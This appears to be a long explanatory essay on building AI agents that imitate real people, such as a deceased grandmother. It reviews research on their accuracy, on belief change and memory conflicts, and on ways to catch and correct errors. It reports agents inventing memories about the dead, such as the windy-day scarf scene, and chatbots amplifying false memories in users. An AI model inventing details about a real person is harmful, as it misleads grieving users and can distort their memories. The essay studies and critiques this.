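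The questions seem to matter more. The people, model and interviews are the same throughout this table, yet the correlation falls from around 0.6 for attitudes to 0.11 for games. Many of Peng and colleagues' outcomes were reactions to new material, which a record of past answers may barely cover. Ahn and colleagues found a similar divide within Twin-2K-500. The agents captured far more of people's particular views on ten public policy questions than on 29 others, although people's views were about equally stable on both sets.

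In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used open models to build agents of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, then tested them on 183 withheld questions from the same survey. The agents reached 0.59 on the same kind of correlation that Peng and colleagues used. Household surveys ask a lot about work, family and living conditions, and answers on these topics tend to imply one another.

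Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but the best correlation between the agents' and people's answers in any set-up was 0.23. They did not test Opus 5.5, so a newer model might do somewhat better. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used three recent models to predict Dutch people's later answers. With the fullest personal records, the models' exact-match rates were close, at 51 to 54 percent, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.4 without any personal information. How much people's answers to a question varied made more difference than the choice of model.

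Giving agents more information about the person can reduce some of these distortions. Park and colleagues' agents that had only demographics agreed with a model that had no personal information 75 percent of the time, and with the person 61 percent of the time. When the agents had the person's interview and survey answers, they agreed with that model 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent. They also leaned slightly more towards the person than towards the demographic stereotype, but they were still excessively rational in the games, with no improvement.

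Peng and colleagues' data are public, but outsiders can't fully check the more favourable study because its interviews have not been released, for privacy reasons. Three of its authors have since founded a company that sells simulations of people.

### Replies instead of ratings

An agent replying to Joan's niece has to write in Joan's words, not just pick an option as a survey agent does. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replies in three settings: posts on a Chinese microblogging site, Telegram messages in several languages, and speeches by characters in eight novels. The model received a new message or scene, along with typically 15 to 30 samples of what the person had written or said before, and had to produce that person's reaction.

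Du and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked the person's real reply from four options. In the free version, the model wrote its own reply, and GPT-5 chose the most faithful option from among that reply and the three wrong ones. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Setting | GPT-5, choosing | GPT-5, writing | Claude Sonnet 4, choosing | Claude Sonnet 4, writing |
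|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblog posts | 47% | 39% | 54% | 38% |
| Telegram messages | 77% | 54% | 84% | 53% |
| Characters in novels | 89% | 53% | 90% | 53% |

Both models did worse when they had to write a reply than when they chose one from a list. The judge also rated how closely each written reply resembled the real one, from 1 to 5, and no model averaged more than 2.13. The high multiple-choice scores for novels are the least convincing, because language models wrote the wrong options and a model could have picked out the one line written by a novelist. The model may also have seen these old books in training.

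Du and colleagues labelled each test item with the abilities it required. Three concern content (keeping to the person's opinions, recalling facts from their history, and reasoning as they would), and three concern style (word choice, tone and sentence structure). Models were best at word choice and opinions, and worst at tone and recall. (The abstract lists sentence structure instead of tone as a weak point, but the detailed results suggest it was tone.) An agent imitating Joan would therefore use her favourite words and hold roughly her views, but sound too warm and fail to recall the footpath. The models were from 2025, and newer ones have probably improved.

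The human baseline is less demanding than it sounds. Three annotators took the multiple-choice test on 50 microblog items and got 64 percent right on average, or 66 percent by majority vote. GPT-5 got 60 percent, which is three fewer correct answers than the majority vote. The annotators were strangers working from the same samples as the model, so their score measures how well an outsider can guess. A friend of the person might have done much better.

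TwinVoice has no equivalent of the retest, since nobody asked the original writers to reply to the same message again a few weeks later. Joan might answer news of a cancelled train with "Fine. Bring bread" one week and "Typical" the next. If the record held one of these replies, a judge would mark an agent down for writing the other. A score of 2.13 out of 5 is therefore hard to interpret, because no one knows how Joan's own second reply would score against her first.

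### What a survey score leaves out

An agent could match 73 percent of Joan's survey answers and still imitate her poorly in conversation. The survey agents returned only the options they chose, so their scores don't measure tone, length or wording.

Park and colleagues' agents also received at most four survey questions at a time, with the source material supplied each time, so they did not have to keep up Joan's manner through forty replies or remember what they had told her niece on Monday. A survey can miss persona drift completely, as the questionnaires did with the simulated ADHD patients.

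In conversation, people also ask about things that the General Social Survey doesn't cover, such as an embarrassing memory or the name of the hotel in the Lake District. Each survey question has a short list of options, and random guessing gets 35 percent of the questions right. An open question about Joan's life has countless possible answers, nearly all of them false.

Errors also add up over a conversation. Suppose the niece asks about ten of Joan's opinions, each as hard to predict as an average survey question, and the errors are independent. The chance that the agent matches Joan's earlier answers on all ten is 0.728¹⁰, or about 4 percent. Joan would match all ten about 10 percent of the time. But she would know that she had changed her mind or never felt strongly, and could say so, while the agent gives its right and wrong guesses in the same way.

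Success in conversation doesn't show that an agent's opinions match the person's either. Acquaintances in the *IMPersona* chats accepted agents whose claims they had reason to doubt. A builder therefore needs to test opinions, facts and manner separately, preferably using letters and answers from Joan that the agent has never seen.

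## What should the agent do when the person changes?

Suppose Joan campaigned against wind turbines near her village in 1998 but had come to support them by 2012. If her niece asks about turbines, the agent could support or oppose them and still agree with something Joan wrote, so the builder has to decide whether the agent should imitate Joan as she was in 1998 or in 2012.

The agent could imitate Joan as she was on a fixed date, such as the day of her last interview. The builder can check this agent against the record, and it won't acquire new opinions after Joan has stopped supervising it. This approach suits a memorial, a historical archive or a researcher who wants to rerun an old survey, but the agent has no information about her life after that date.

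The agent could imitate Joan as she is today. Allaire's employees, for example, want to know what he thinks of a plan this week, and last year's view could mislead them. Keeping the agent current works only while the source person is alive and keeps supplying material, but a living person can also correct the agent.

The agent could also imitate Joan as she would have become. If she died in 2015, her grandchildren may want to know what she would have thought of the pandemic, or of the people they married. Many bereaved families probably want this version, and it is the hardest to check because nobody can supply the right answer.

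It is hard to hold an agent even to a fixed date. Zhang and Ma built agents of people who had answered repeated surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied whether the prompt gave the survey date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. For three of the four models, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point, although the models usually recognised the dates. The people's answers may not have depended much on the date. But Zhang and Ma also suggest that giving a date mainly leads a model to use what it learned about the period in hindsight. A builder who wants Joan as she was in March 2020 can remove her later letters from the memory store, but the model will still contain information about how the pandemic went.

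### One person, several voices

People also change from one listener to the next. An interviewee in *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) observed that we speak differently with a parent, a friend and a partner. If most of Joan's surviving letters went to her sister, an agent with one voice will talk to everybody the way Joan wrote to her sister.

*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) built this into an early chatbot. It represented each person by a list of numbers, v, and combined the speaker i with the listener j:

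V_ij = tanh(W_1 v_i + W_2 v_j)

The model learns the matrices W_1 and W_2, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. The same speaker therefore answers different listeners differently. Few datasets show one speaker with many partners, so the model infers the missing pairs from similar ones. If Joan never wrote to her nephew, the model would rely on how people like her write to people like him, though she might have written to him differently.

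These adjustments have limits. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) examined 956 pairs of emails and first replies and found that writers kept their own style instead of moving towards their partner's. The emails came from Gmane, though, an archive of public mailing lists, where everyone can see a reply to one person. Joan could also be more formal with her solicitor without adopting the solicitor's style. Her agent can reasonably keep her characteristic wording throughout while varying how warm and frank it is.

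The agent should give everyone the same facts about Joan's life. Opinions are harder to handle because Joan may tell the vicar that she enjoyed his sermon and tell her sister that it was endless. An agent that tells the vicar his sermon was endless is consistent with what Joan told her sister, but it isn't behaving as Joan would.

### Beliefs now and in a new situation

An agent meant to keep up with Joan, or to continue after her death, has to predict how she would respond to situations she never discussed. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 people, who remained from more than 120 after quality checks. The participants rated their support for universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and denser housing from 1 to 10, and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for changed situations, such as one in which cameras kept footage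 for only two days. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning, in 8 to 20 exchanges.

In 356 questions, the models had to infer a current belief from the interview, such as whether more reliable technology would make the person favour cameras more or less. In another 1,386, they had to predict ratings in a new situation. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 1 point on the five-point scale or 2 points on the ten-point scale.

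| Source of the answers | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best result | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The latest version of the paper confirms the 78, 69 and 86 percent in press coverage such as Huxiu's *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026). The 78 and 69 percent aren't directly comparable, because the two tasks have different scoring rules. For a fairer comparison, the best result closes 62 percent of the gap between the most common answer and the participants' own retest for current beliefs, but 38 percent for new situations, so predicting a response to something new is harder. The retest figures come from only 13 people, and the newest models in the comparison are from late 2025.

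The person's own interview clearly mattered. GPT-4o got 39.8 percent of the new situations right from demographics alone, 63.1 percent with the person's interview and survey answers, and 39.3 percent with somebody else's interview. But always choosing the most common answer scores 58.2 percent without any knowledge of the individual, so most of that gain only brought GPT-4o up to that baseline. The benefit also didn't carry over between topics. When Qwen2.5-32B predicted views on housing from an interview about cameras, its accuracy fell from 62 to 25 percent.

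Longer interviews improved accuracy on current beliefs but did not reliably improve it on new situations. For 43 percent of participant-topic pairs, accuracy on new situations was the same whether the model read five exchanges, the whole interview or something in between. Where length did matter, shorter interviews usually worked better. Accuracy held up when Li and colleagues replaced everything after the first seven exchanges with unrelated talk about the weather, but it dropped sharply when they removed the first seven instead. The early answers apparently contained most of the useful evidence, perhaps because people give their main reasons first.

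Models were particularly poor at judging whether someone would change their mind at all, and they tended to predict no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about this 49 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the participants' own retest. It was much better at predicting the direction of a change, at 89 percent. An interview may show that Joan cares about cost without showing how large a saving would change her mind. The healthcare percentages appear to come from a test of only 47 items, so they are rough, but models had the same weakness on the other two topics.

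All of these changes were hypothetical. Participants reported what they would think if rents fell or cameras kept less footage, and people may predict their own reactions badly. *HugAgent* therefore tests an ability an agent would need to age as Joan would have, but it doesn't follow anyone over time.

### Ageing an invented person

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, came closer to testing change over a life, though with invented people. They had 11 models play 100 personas, each of whom filled in a personality questionnaire before and after reflecting on a life event such as a divorce or a promotion. Long-term studies of people gave an expected direction of change for 27 combinations of event and trait. Across the models, the personas mostly changed in the expected direction for 14 of the 27 combinations.

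Every model got the effect of retirement wrong. People on average become less conscientious after they retire, but the personas tended to become more conscientious. If a builder tells Joan's agent that she retired in 2019, the agent may portray her as a tireless volunteer because that makes a better story.

Only 11 to 16 percent of the personas' changes fell within the human range, which Wang and colleagues put at 0.035 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This result is also less damning than it looks, because the range describes average changes, and individuals vary widely around an average. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, only about 8 percent of real people would fall within that range.

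The changes on the questionnaire were also only weakly related to changes in the personas' decisions. In a separate check with eight models, the correlation between changes in traits and changes in concrete decisions was never above 0.11. A persona could report that a divorce had made it more anxious and then make much the same choices as before.

### Matching a range of possible lives

Nobody could predict the exact course of Joan's next ten years, including Joan. Luc Brunet therefore argues in *Identity from the Outside* that a long-running agent should match the range of responses she might give. Brunet divides what an observer sees of a person into six parts:

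- three states: the machinery that produces speech and action, the person's dispositions (such as values and style), and their memory
- one process: the way experience changes them
- two inputs: the situation of the moment, and events with lasting consequences for the person

In symbols, a person in state σ_t, in situation c_t, produces a response o_t, and an event x_t then helps to determine their next state:

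o_t ~ P(· | σ_t, c_t)
σ_{t+1} ~ K(· | σ_t, c_t, x_t)

A builder can copy much of Joan's state from her letters. K, the rule by which events alter her, is much harder to copy, because the letters show only a few of its results. When the council closed a footpath, Joan stopped trusting the council, but a neighbour with the same opinions might have kept trusting it. The two would then answer differently, even though a copy of Joan's opinions made the day before would have fitted both. Brunet admits that the six parts overlap, but the split between state and process fits the evidence so far, in which models were better at inferring what people believed than at predicting when they would change.

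Brunet borrows a comparison from meteorology. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next April, but they know how wet April usually is. The "climate" of a person is

P(response | history, context)

The circumstances in which a person behaves a certain way matter, because two people can be cheerful equally often, one at parties and the other when alone. Brunet calls it a category error to compare an agent with what the person actually did six months later, because the person might have acted differently if those months were rerun.

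This goes too far, because if no single outcome counts against the agent, a builder can excuse any mistake as one of the lives Joan might have led. A range of possible lives can be tested only if the agent assigns probabilities to them beforehand.

Each life happens once, but it contains many questions, and forecasters face the same problem. No particular day ever recurs, yet anyone can check whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days for which they gave a 70 percent chance. Suppose two agents predict Joan's answers to 100 new yes-or-no questions, and she says yes to 60:

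- Agent P knows only what people in general think and gives yes a probability of 0.6 every time.
- Agent Q gives 0.9 on 50 questions, of which Joan says yes to 45, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which she says yes to 15.

Both agents' probabilities are accurate on average, but Q knows more about Joan. A proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities, brings this out. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and lower is better:

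P: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
Q: ½ (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.15

Brunet recommends scoring rules of this kind. If Joan has died, a builder can still make an agent from her letters up to 2005 and score its predictions of what she wrote afterwards.

It would not be enough to check only that the agent's answers vary as much as people's do, because the spread would be the same if each person's predictions were swapped with someone else's. In one comparison by Ahn and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the typical spread of agents' answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the agents then captured less than half as much of people's particular views as before.

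Predictions about a whole life are still hard to test. A single stroke could change Joan's answers to dozens of questions, so 100 answers from one life are not 100 independent trials. Researchers could instead pool results from many people. If 200 agents, each imitating a different person, give ranges that should contain the real outcome 80 percent of the time, about 160 of the ranges should contain it. That result would validate the method, but it wouldn't show whether Joan's range was one of the roughly 40 that missed. Brunet concedes that nobody can observe the lives a person didn't lead, and that any estimate of them depends on a model whose assumptions researchers should report.

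The agent also shouldn't pick a new answer in every session just because several are possible. Joan might have come to like the new solar farm or to loathe it, but she wouldn't have switched from one to the other within a week. As with the invented honeymoon, once the agent has taken a position on something the record doesn't settle, it should keep that position until there is a reason to change it.

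### When the newest statement is wrong

If the entries in the memory store are dated, an agent imitating Joan as she was in 2005 can limit its search to what she had written by then. An agent imitating Joan as she is today must also identify which entries still apply.

The usual assumption is that the newest entry is correct. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, instructs its judge to treat a user's newer preference as correct and the older one as outdated. This is reasonable for an assistant, whose user can object, but riskier for an agent that speaks for someone who isn't in the conversation.

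Suppose Joan wrote about her house every two years from 1998 to 2020, and each time said she would never leave it. In 2021, the week after a pipe burst, she told her sister that she was selling it. She never mentioned selling again and did not move. A system that replaces old facts with new ones would still portray her as wanting to sell.

Weighting recent entries more heavily may not help. Suppose each letter has a weight of 0.5^(a/h), where a is its age in years and h is the half-life. With a half-life of one year, the letter about selling has 60 percent of the total weight, and the other twelve share the rest. With a half-life of five years, it has 22 percent. These shares stay the same as the letters age, because all the weights shrink in proportion. No single half-life suits both her address, which needs a short one, and her attachment to the house, which needs a long one. Old letters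 may add little to an agent's style, as the plateau after eight years of one volunteer's messages suggested, but they are the best evidence that a view is settled.

*PACMI* partly addresses this by having a model label pairs of memories. One label marks two memories that can both be true at different times, which fits Joan's views on turbines. It also instructs the model not to treat a stable preference as outdated merely because something newer exists. Before answering, the system checks whether the question assumes a fact that has since changed. But it still relies on a model to distinguish a lasting change of mind from a temporary mood.

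Some new facts should override old ones only for a while. Chao and colleagues describe a cyclist with a broken leg, who may ride to work again once it heals. In another of their examples, someone who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the person has moved away, but in a real archive they might be on holiday.

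It therefore makes sense to treat different kinds of entries differently:

| Kind of entry | Example | If a newer entry disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Past event | Honeymoon in the Lake District | Keep the original unless there is evidence that it was wrong |
| Current state | Address | Use the newer one and keep the old one with its dates |
| Temporary state | Broken leg | Apply it for a limited time, then check whether the old habit has resumed |
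| Opinion or wish | Never wants to leave the house | Keep both, and wait for her to repeat the new view or act on it |

The builder could also write a short, dated history of each important opinion, with links to the letters, because search did worst on gradual change in the CloneMem test. If the niece then asks about the house, the agent can say that it once threatened to sell after a burst pipe but never wanted to live anywhere else.

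## Who can catch and correct the agent's mistakes?

Suppose the agent wrongly tells Joan's niece that the honeymoon was in Lisbon. If Joan is alive and reads the reply, she can correct it in a minute. If she is alive but never sees the conversation, the mistake lasts until her niece happens to mention Lisbon to her. If Joan is dead, the mistake may never be corrected.

### While the person can still object

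Only the source person can recognise some errors, such as the invented fall onto a table of snacks. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) put themselves in that position in *Synthetic afterlives*, which examined four platforms that claim to preserve or recreate people. They uploaded their own videos, messages and voice notes, and in some trials they played the bereaved relative, according to King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI*. Joan could likewise question her own agent before her family uses it.

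A rehearsal won't cover everything her family will ask, so she would also have to check what the agent says later. That quickly becomes too much work for a popular agent. Lenny Rachitsky's holds about 100 conversations a day, and reading them at two minutes each would take more than three hours. If he read five at random instead, an error that comes up in one conversation a day would have a 5 percent chance of being in that day's sample, so on average about 20 people would hear it before he found it. Having the software extract each new claim about the source person and show it to them once would take less of their time. It would also be more private, because Joan would see "honeymoon in Lisbon" without seeing what else her niece had confided.

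Joan's corrections aren't always improvements. She may misjudge her own tone, or prefer her family to forget that she once campaigned against wind turbines. So the builder should keep both her correction and the original letter, with a date on each.

If the source person doesn't see the agent's conversations, someone else has to suspect a mistake and ask them about it. Allaire's employees will learn that his agent misjudged his opinion if they bring him an idea it approved and he rejects it. But he never hears about the ideas it talks them out of, so the agent could be too discouraging for months without anyone noticing, unless someone occasionally sends him the ideas it turned down. *Non-death loss and GenAI* discusses agents that imitate people who are alive but absent from the user's life. Users of these agents may be unable or unwilling to ask the real person anything.

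### Twenty-six people and their dead

After the source person dies, only the survivors and the source record are left to check the agent against. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a simulation of a dead person for at least a month. They recruited participants on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. Half of the participants had an agent of a grandparent, and seven had one of a parent. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot.

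The same participants who chose what to tell the agent also judged its answers and corrected it when it seemed wrong. A 40-year-old woman told her agent, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She told the interviewers that she would gradually forget her father's stern side, because she didn't want him to be like that. Her corrections may have made the agent more like her father, or more like the father she preferred. A 34-year-old man excused the agent's lapses instead, because his uncle had been old and it was normal for him to forget things.

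The clearest case of an invented memory came from a 29-year-old woman who showed an old photograph to the agent imitating her grandmother. The agent replied that it had been very windy that day, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. She didn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the agent had invented it.

Nobody can now tell whether the scene happened, but she could have found out where the agent got it, because she had supplied its information about her grandmother herself. If she never mentioned the scarf, the agent made up the story, perhaps drawing on the photograph, even if something similar did happen.

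Li and Lan conclude that invented memories blur with real ones over time. They quote only one participant who doubted a memory in this way, don't report how many others did, and didn't test anyone's memory. Interviews could easily miss the worst cases, since a person who has fully absorbed a false memory wouldn't know to report it. On the other hand, Li and Lan acknowledge that their recruits may have been unusually open to the technology, and many participants were wary of relying on it too much. An agent's memory errors often reminded them that they were talking to a machine.

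Experiments provide firmer evidence that AI can change memories, though they did not test memories of loved ones. In a September 2026 paper, Sim, Eiger and Kohno used 25-second animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of 20 AI summaries left out the collision, and that people who read a summary with a wrong detail tended to remember the clip that way. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) simulated interviews with crime witnesses. It compared a generative chatbot with a scripted chatbot, a survey and a control condition, and found that the generative chatbot amplified false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes another experiment, in which a chatbot increased false memories by including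 slight misinformation in the conversation.

A car crash in a video means little to the viewer. Someone's memory of their grandmother's character is presumably harder to overwrite than a memory of that crash, but their memory of a single windy afternoon twenty years ago may be easier to change.

### Ward's argument

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this harm "mnemonic distortion" in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (Philosophy & Technology, November 2026). It occurs when an agent's false statements about a dead person become part of how the living remember that person. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out the argument.

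An agent's replies may repeat something the person wrote, extrapolate from it, or be invented, but they all appear in the same voice on the same screen. Ward calls this "boundary conflation" and compares it to a biography of an author the reader knows well. Much of the book matches what the reader knows, so the reader also believes the new parts. If some of these are invented and not marked as such, they still change the reader's picture of the author.

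Ward adds that people overestimate how accurate language models are, treat a source that responds as more capable than one that doesn't, and may think less clearly while grieving. Even users who want only company from the agent can be misled. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what their real father would have thought, whereas a photograph of him contains no new claims.

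Ward concedes that human memory is already reconstructive, that a sibling's version of events can also change it, and that the risk from agents depends on their design.

The best reply is to compare remembering someone with the agent to remembering them without it. A memory scientist argues in Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die* that memories of the dead can be false without any machine. They also fade, which some call a "second loss". *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* imagines a teenager who loses her father and might later forget how it felt to be loved and guided by him. An agent with his jokes and manner of speaking could remind her. A 19-year-old in the Fudan study said that conversations with such an agent had deepened her vague memories of her grandmother. So an agent that invents a detail but brings back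 many real memories might leave its user with a more accurate memory overall.

Even an inaccurate picture of a dead relative might help. The therapist Robert Neimeyer sometimes asks patients to imagine the relative healed of the pain that person carried in life. A writer for Scientific American described a similar effect from an AI ghost, which gave them a glimpse of a different version of the father they usually remembered with bitterness.

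This is a good reason not to reject such agents altogether, but it doesn't justify inventing details. The hundred real afternoons come from the source record, and the agent could recall them without adding the scarf. Neimeyer's patients also know that they are imagining. The philosopher Michael Cholbi goes further and argues that photos, videos and letters convey the dead more vividly than an avatar does.

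The comparison with siblings also has limits. Telakivi describes conversational agents as "quasi-social partners" in shared remembering, but a sibling who misremembers the windy day may have been there, and other relatives can argue with them about it. Researchers could test whether agents help or harm on balance by asking mourners about events documented in letters or videos, before and after several months with an agent. They could then compare the answers with those of mourners who had no agent.

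### Showing where a claim comes from

If Ward is right that the danger depends on design, the most direct remedy is to restore the boundaries between what the person said, what the agent infers and what it makes up. For Joan's agent, the software could do this in four steps:

1. It splits each reply into separate claims about Joan.
2. It looks for a passage in her letters that supports each claim.
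3. It labels the claim as stated in the record, inferred from it, or unsupported.
4. It shows the label outside Joan's voice, with a link that opens the letter.

The second step has to test whether the source supports the claim, not just whether they share a subject. A letter about planning a honeymoon may be relevant to a claim about Lisbon, but it doesn't support the claim if it never mentions the city. A link to a letter can't show that the letter is true, since Joan may have misremembered or fibbed. But it gives the family something to check and separates her words from the agent's earlier replies, where inventions saved as memories originate.

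Some commercial services avoid invented details by playing back recordings. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, which retrieves stories and photographs the person recorded, and StoryFile, which responds to questions with the person's recorded video answers. Such a system may play the wrong clip, but it won't make up details about the person's life. However, it can't discuss a grandchild born after the recording.

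People may pay little attention to labels during a conversation. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people talk with agents that spoke as the dead person, in the first person, and agents that spoke about the dead person in the third person. Participants preferred the first-person agents for their immediacy and often ignored the distinction. If people can overlook the difference between "I" and "she", they could also overlook a small tag reading "inferred". The labels would still be useful afterwards. For example, the woman who wondered about the scarf could have looked it up the next day.

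### When the record is silent

An agent that declines to answer when it doesn't know avoids inventing facts, but it can be less convincing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one* reports that in the study by Manning and colleagues, invented facts seemed to have little effect on the overall experience, while wrong endearments such as "champ" or "sweetie" put people off. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) also reports that emotional fit may matter more than perfect accuracy. The sessions could be moving. One woman said of her grandmother, "I can see her. I can feel her," according to the University of Colorado Boulder's account.

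A company that improves its agent by following users' ratings would therefore have good reason to fix the endearments but little reason to fix the factual errors. Fixing the endearments would also remove a warning sign, because a jarring word reminds users that they are talking to a machine.

Users can catch some of an agent's mistakes by comparing what it says with their memories, but not all of them. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, one interviewee said that an agent very different from their memories would seem ridiculous and make them realise it wasn't their loved one. But the granddaughter couldn't have caught the scarf mistake this way, because it didn't contradict anything she remembered. And if an agent gradually changes a user's memories, the user will be checking it against memories it has influenced.

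In Park and colleagues' interviews, people stated only about 10 percent of their survey answers and implied another 31 percent. An agent that answered only when the person had stated the answer in the interview would therefore decline about nine questions in ten, and one that also drew inferences would decline about six in ten. Declining that often would lose many correct guesses, since agents that always answered were right 69 percent of the time. However, a fact such as the name of a hotel is much harder to guess than a survey answer.

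When to decline depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. If the agent's answer has probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

While Joan is alive and reviewing the agent's claims, a mistake might do about as much harm as a right answer does good. With c = 1, the agent should answer if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. After her death, when a mistake may never be corrected, c might be 9, which raises the threshold to 90 percent. The agent should then decline more often, just when her family may most want it to talk. The value of c also depends on the question, because a wrong answer to "Did you ever forgive me?" could do much more harm than a wrong guess about whether she preferred tea.

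The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and models are often poor at recognising when a record doesn't contain the answer. Building the limit into the search can help. In Tang and colleagues' tests on novels, ReverieMem correctly declined far more often than ordinary retrieval did, and it also answered slightly more of the other questions correctly. A test that penalises evasive replies, as *PICON* does, should not penalise an imitation agent for declining because the record lacks the answer.

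The wording matters too. ReverieMem's characters admit ignorance in their own voices, which is harmless in a novel. If Joan's agent says "I don't remember", it makes a false claim about Joan, who surely remembered her honeymoon. Her niece might also explain it away, as the man in the Fudan study did with his uncle's age. "Not in the letters. Ask your mother" is accurate, sounds like Joan, and sends her niece to someone who might know. It also reminds the niece that she is talking to a machine, which no wording can entirely avoid.

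### Corrections and retests

When someone finds a mistake, the builder has to correct it everywhere. If the agent has told several relatives something false about Lisbon, changing one entry leaves the error in saved replies and any summaries that repeat it. The builder needs to remove or mark all of these and tell the relatives who heard the error. A log of who heard each claim lets the builder identify them.

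A correction typed into the chat may last only until the session ends, unless the software saves it. If a relative makes the correction, the software should save it as that relative's account, not as Joan's. Otherwise the agent's portrayal of Joan will gradually shift toward the account of whichever family member talks to it most.

Any change to the model or the memory store can bring back old errors or introduce new ones. *Conversational AI and the Temporal Ecology of Self-Reflection* notes that users can experience a provider's update as the loss of an attachment figure, and that a system's memory also changes during ordinary use. So besides the regular checks with a fixed list of questions, a builder should test the agent after each model update and major memory change, preferably before the family talks to the new version.

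The test should include questions the record answers, questions it doesn't, and everyday messages, so that someone who knew Joan can judge the tone of the replies. It should also recheck every mistake that has already been corrected. Short tests can miss many mistakes. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the others, it has a 35 percent chance of passing a ten-question test without a mistake. With 30 questions, the chance falls to 4 percent.

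Joan can help most by writing some of these questions and answers herself, including some on topics she would want the agent to stay silent about. The builder should keep them out of the agent's memory store so that the agent can't look up the answers. The builder can continue using them after her death.
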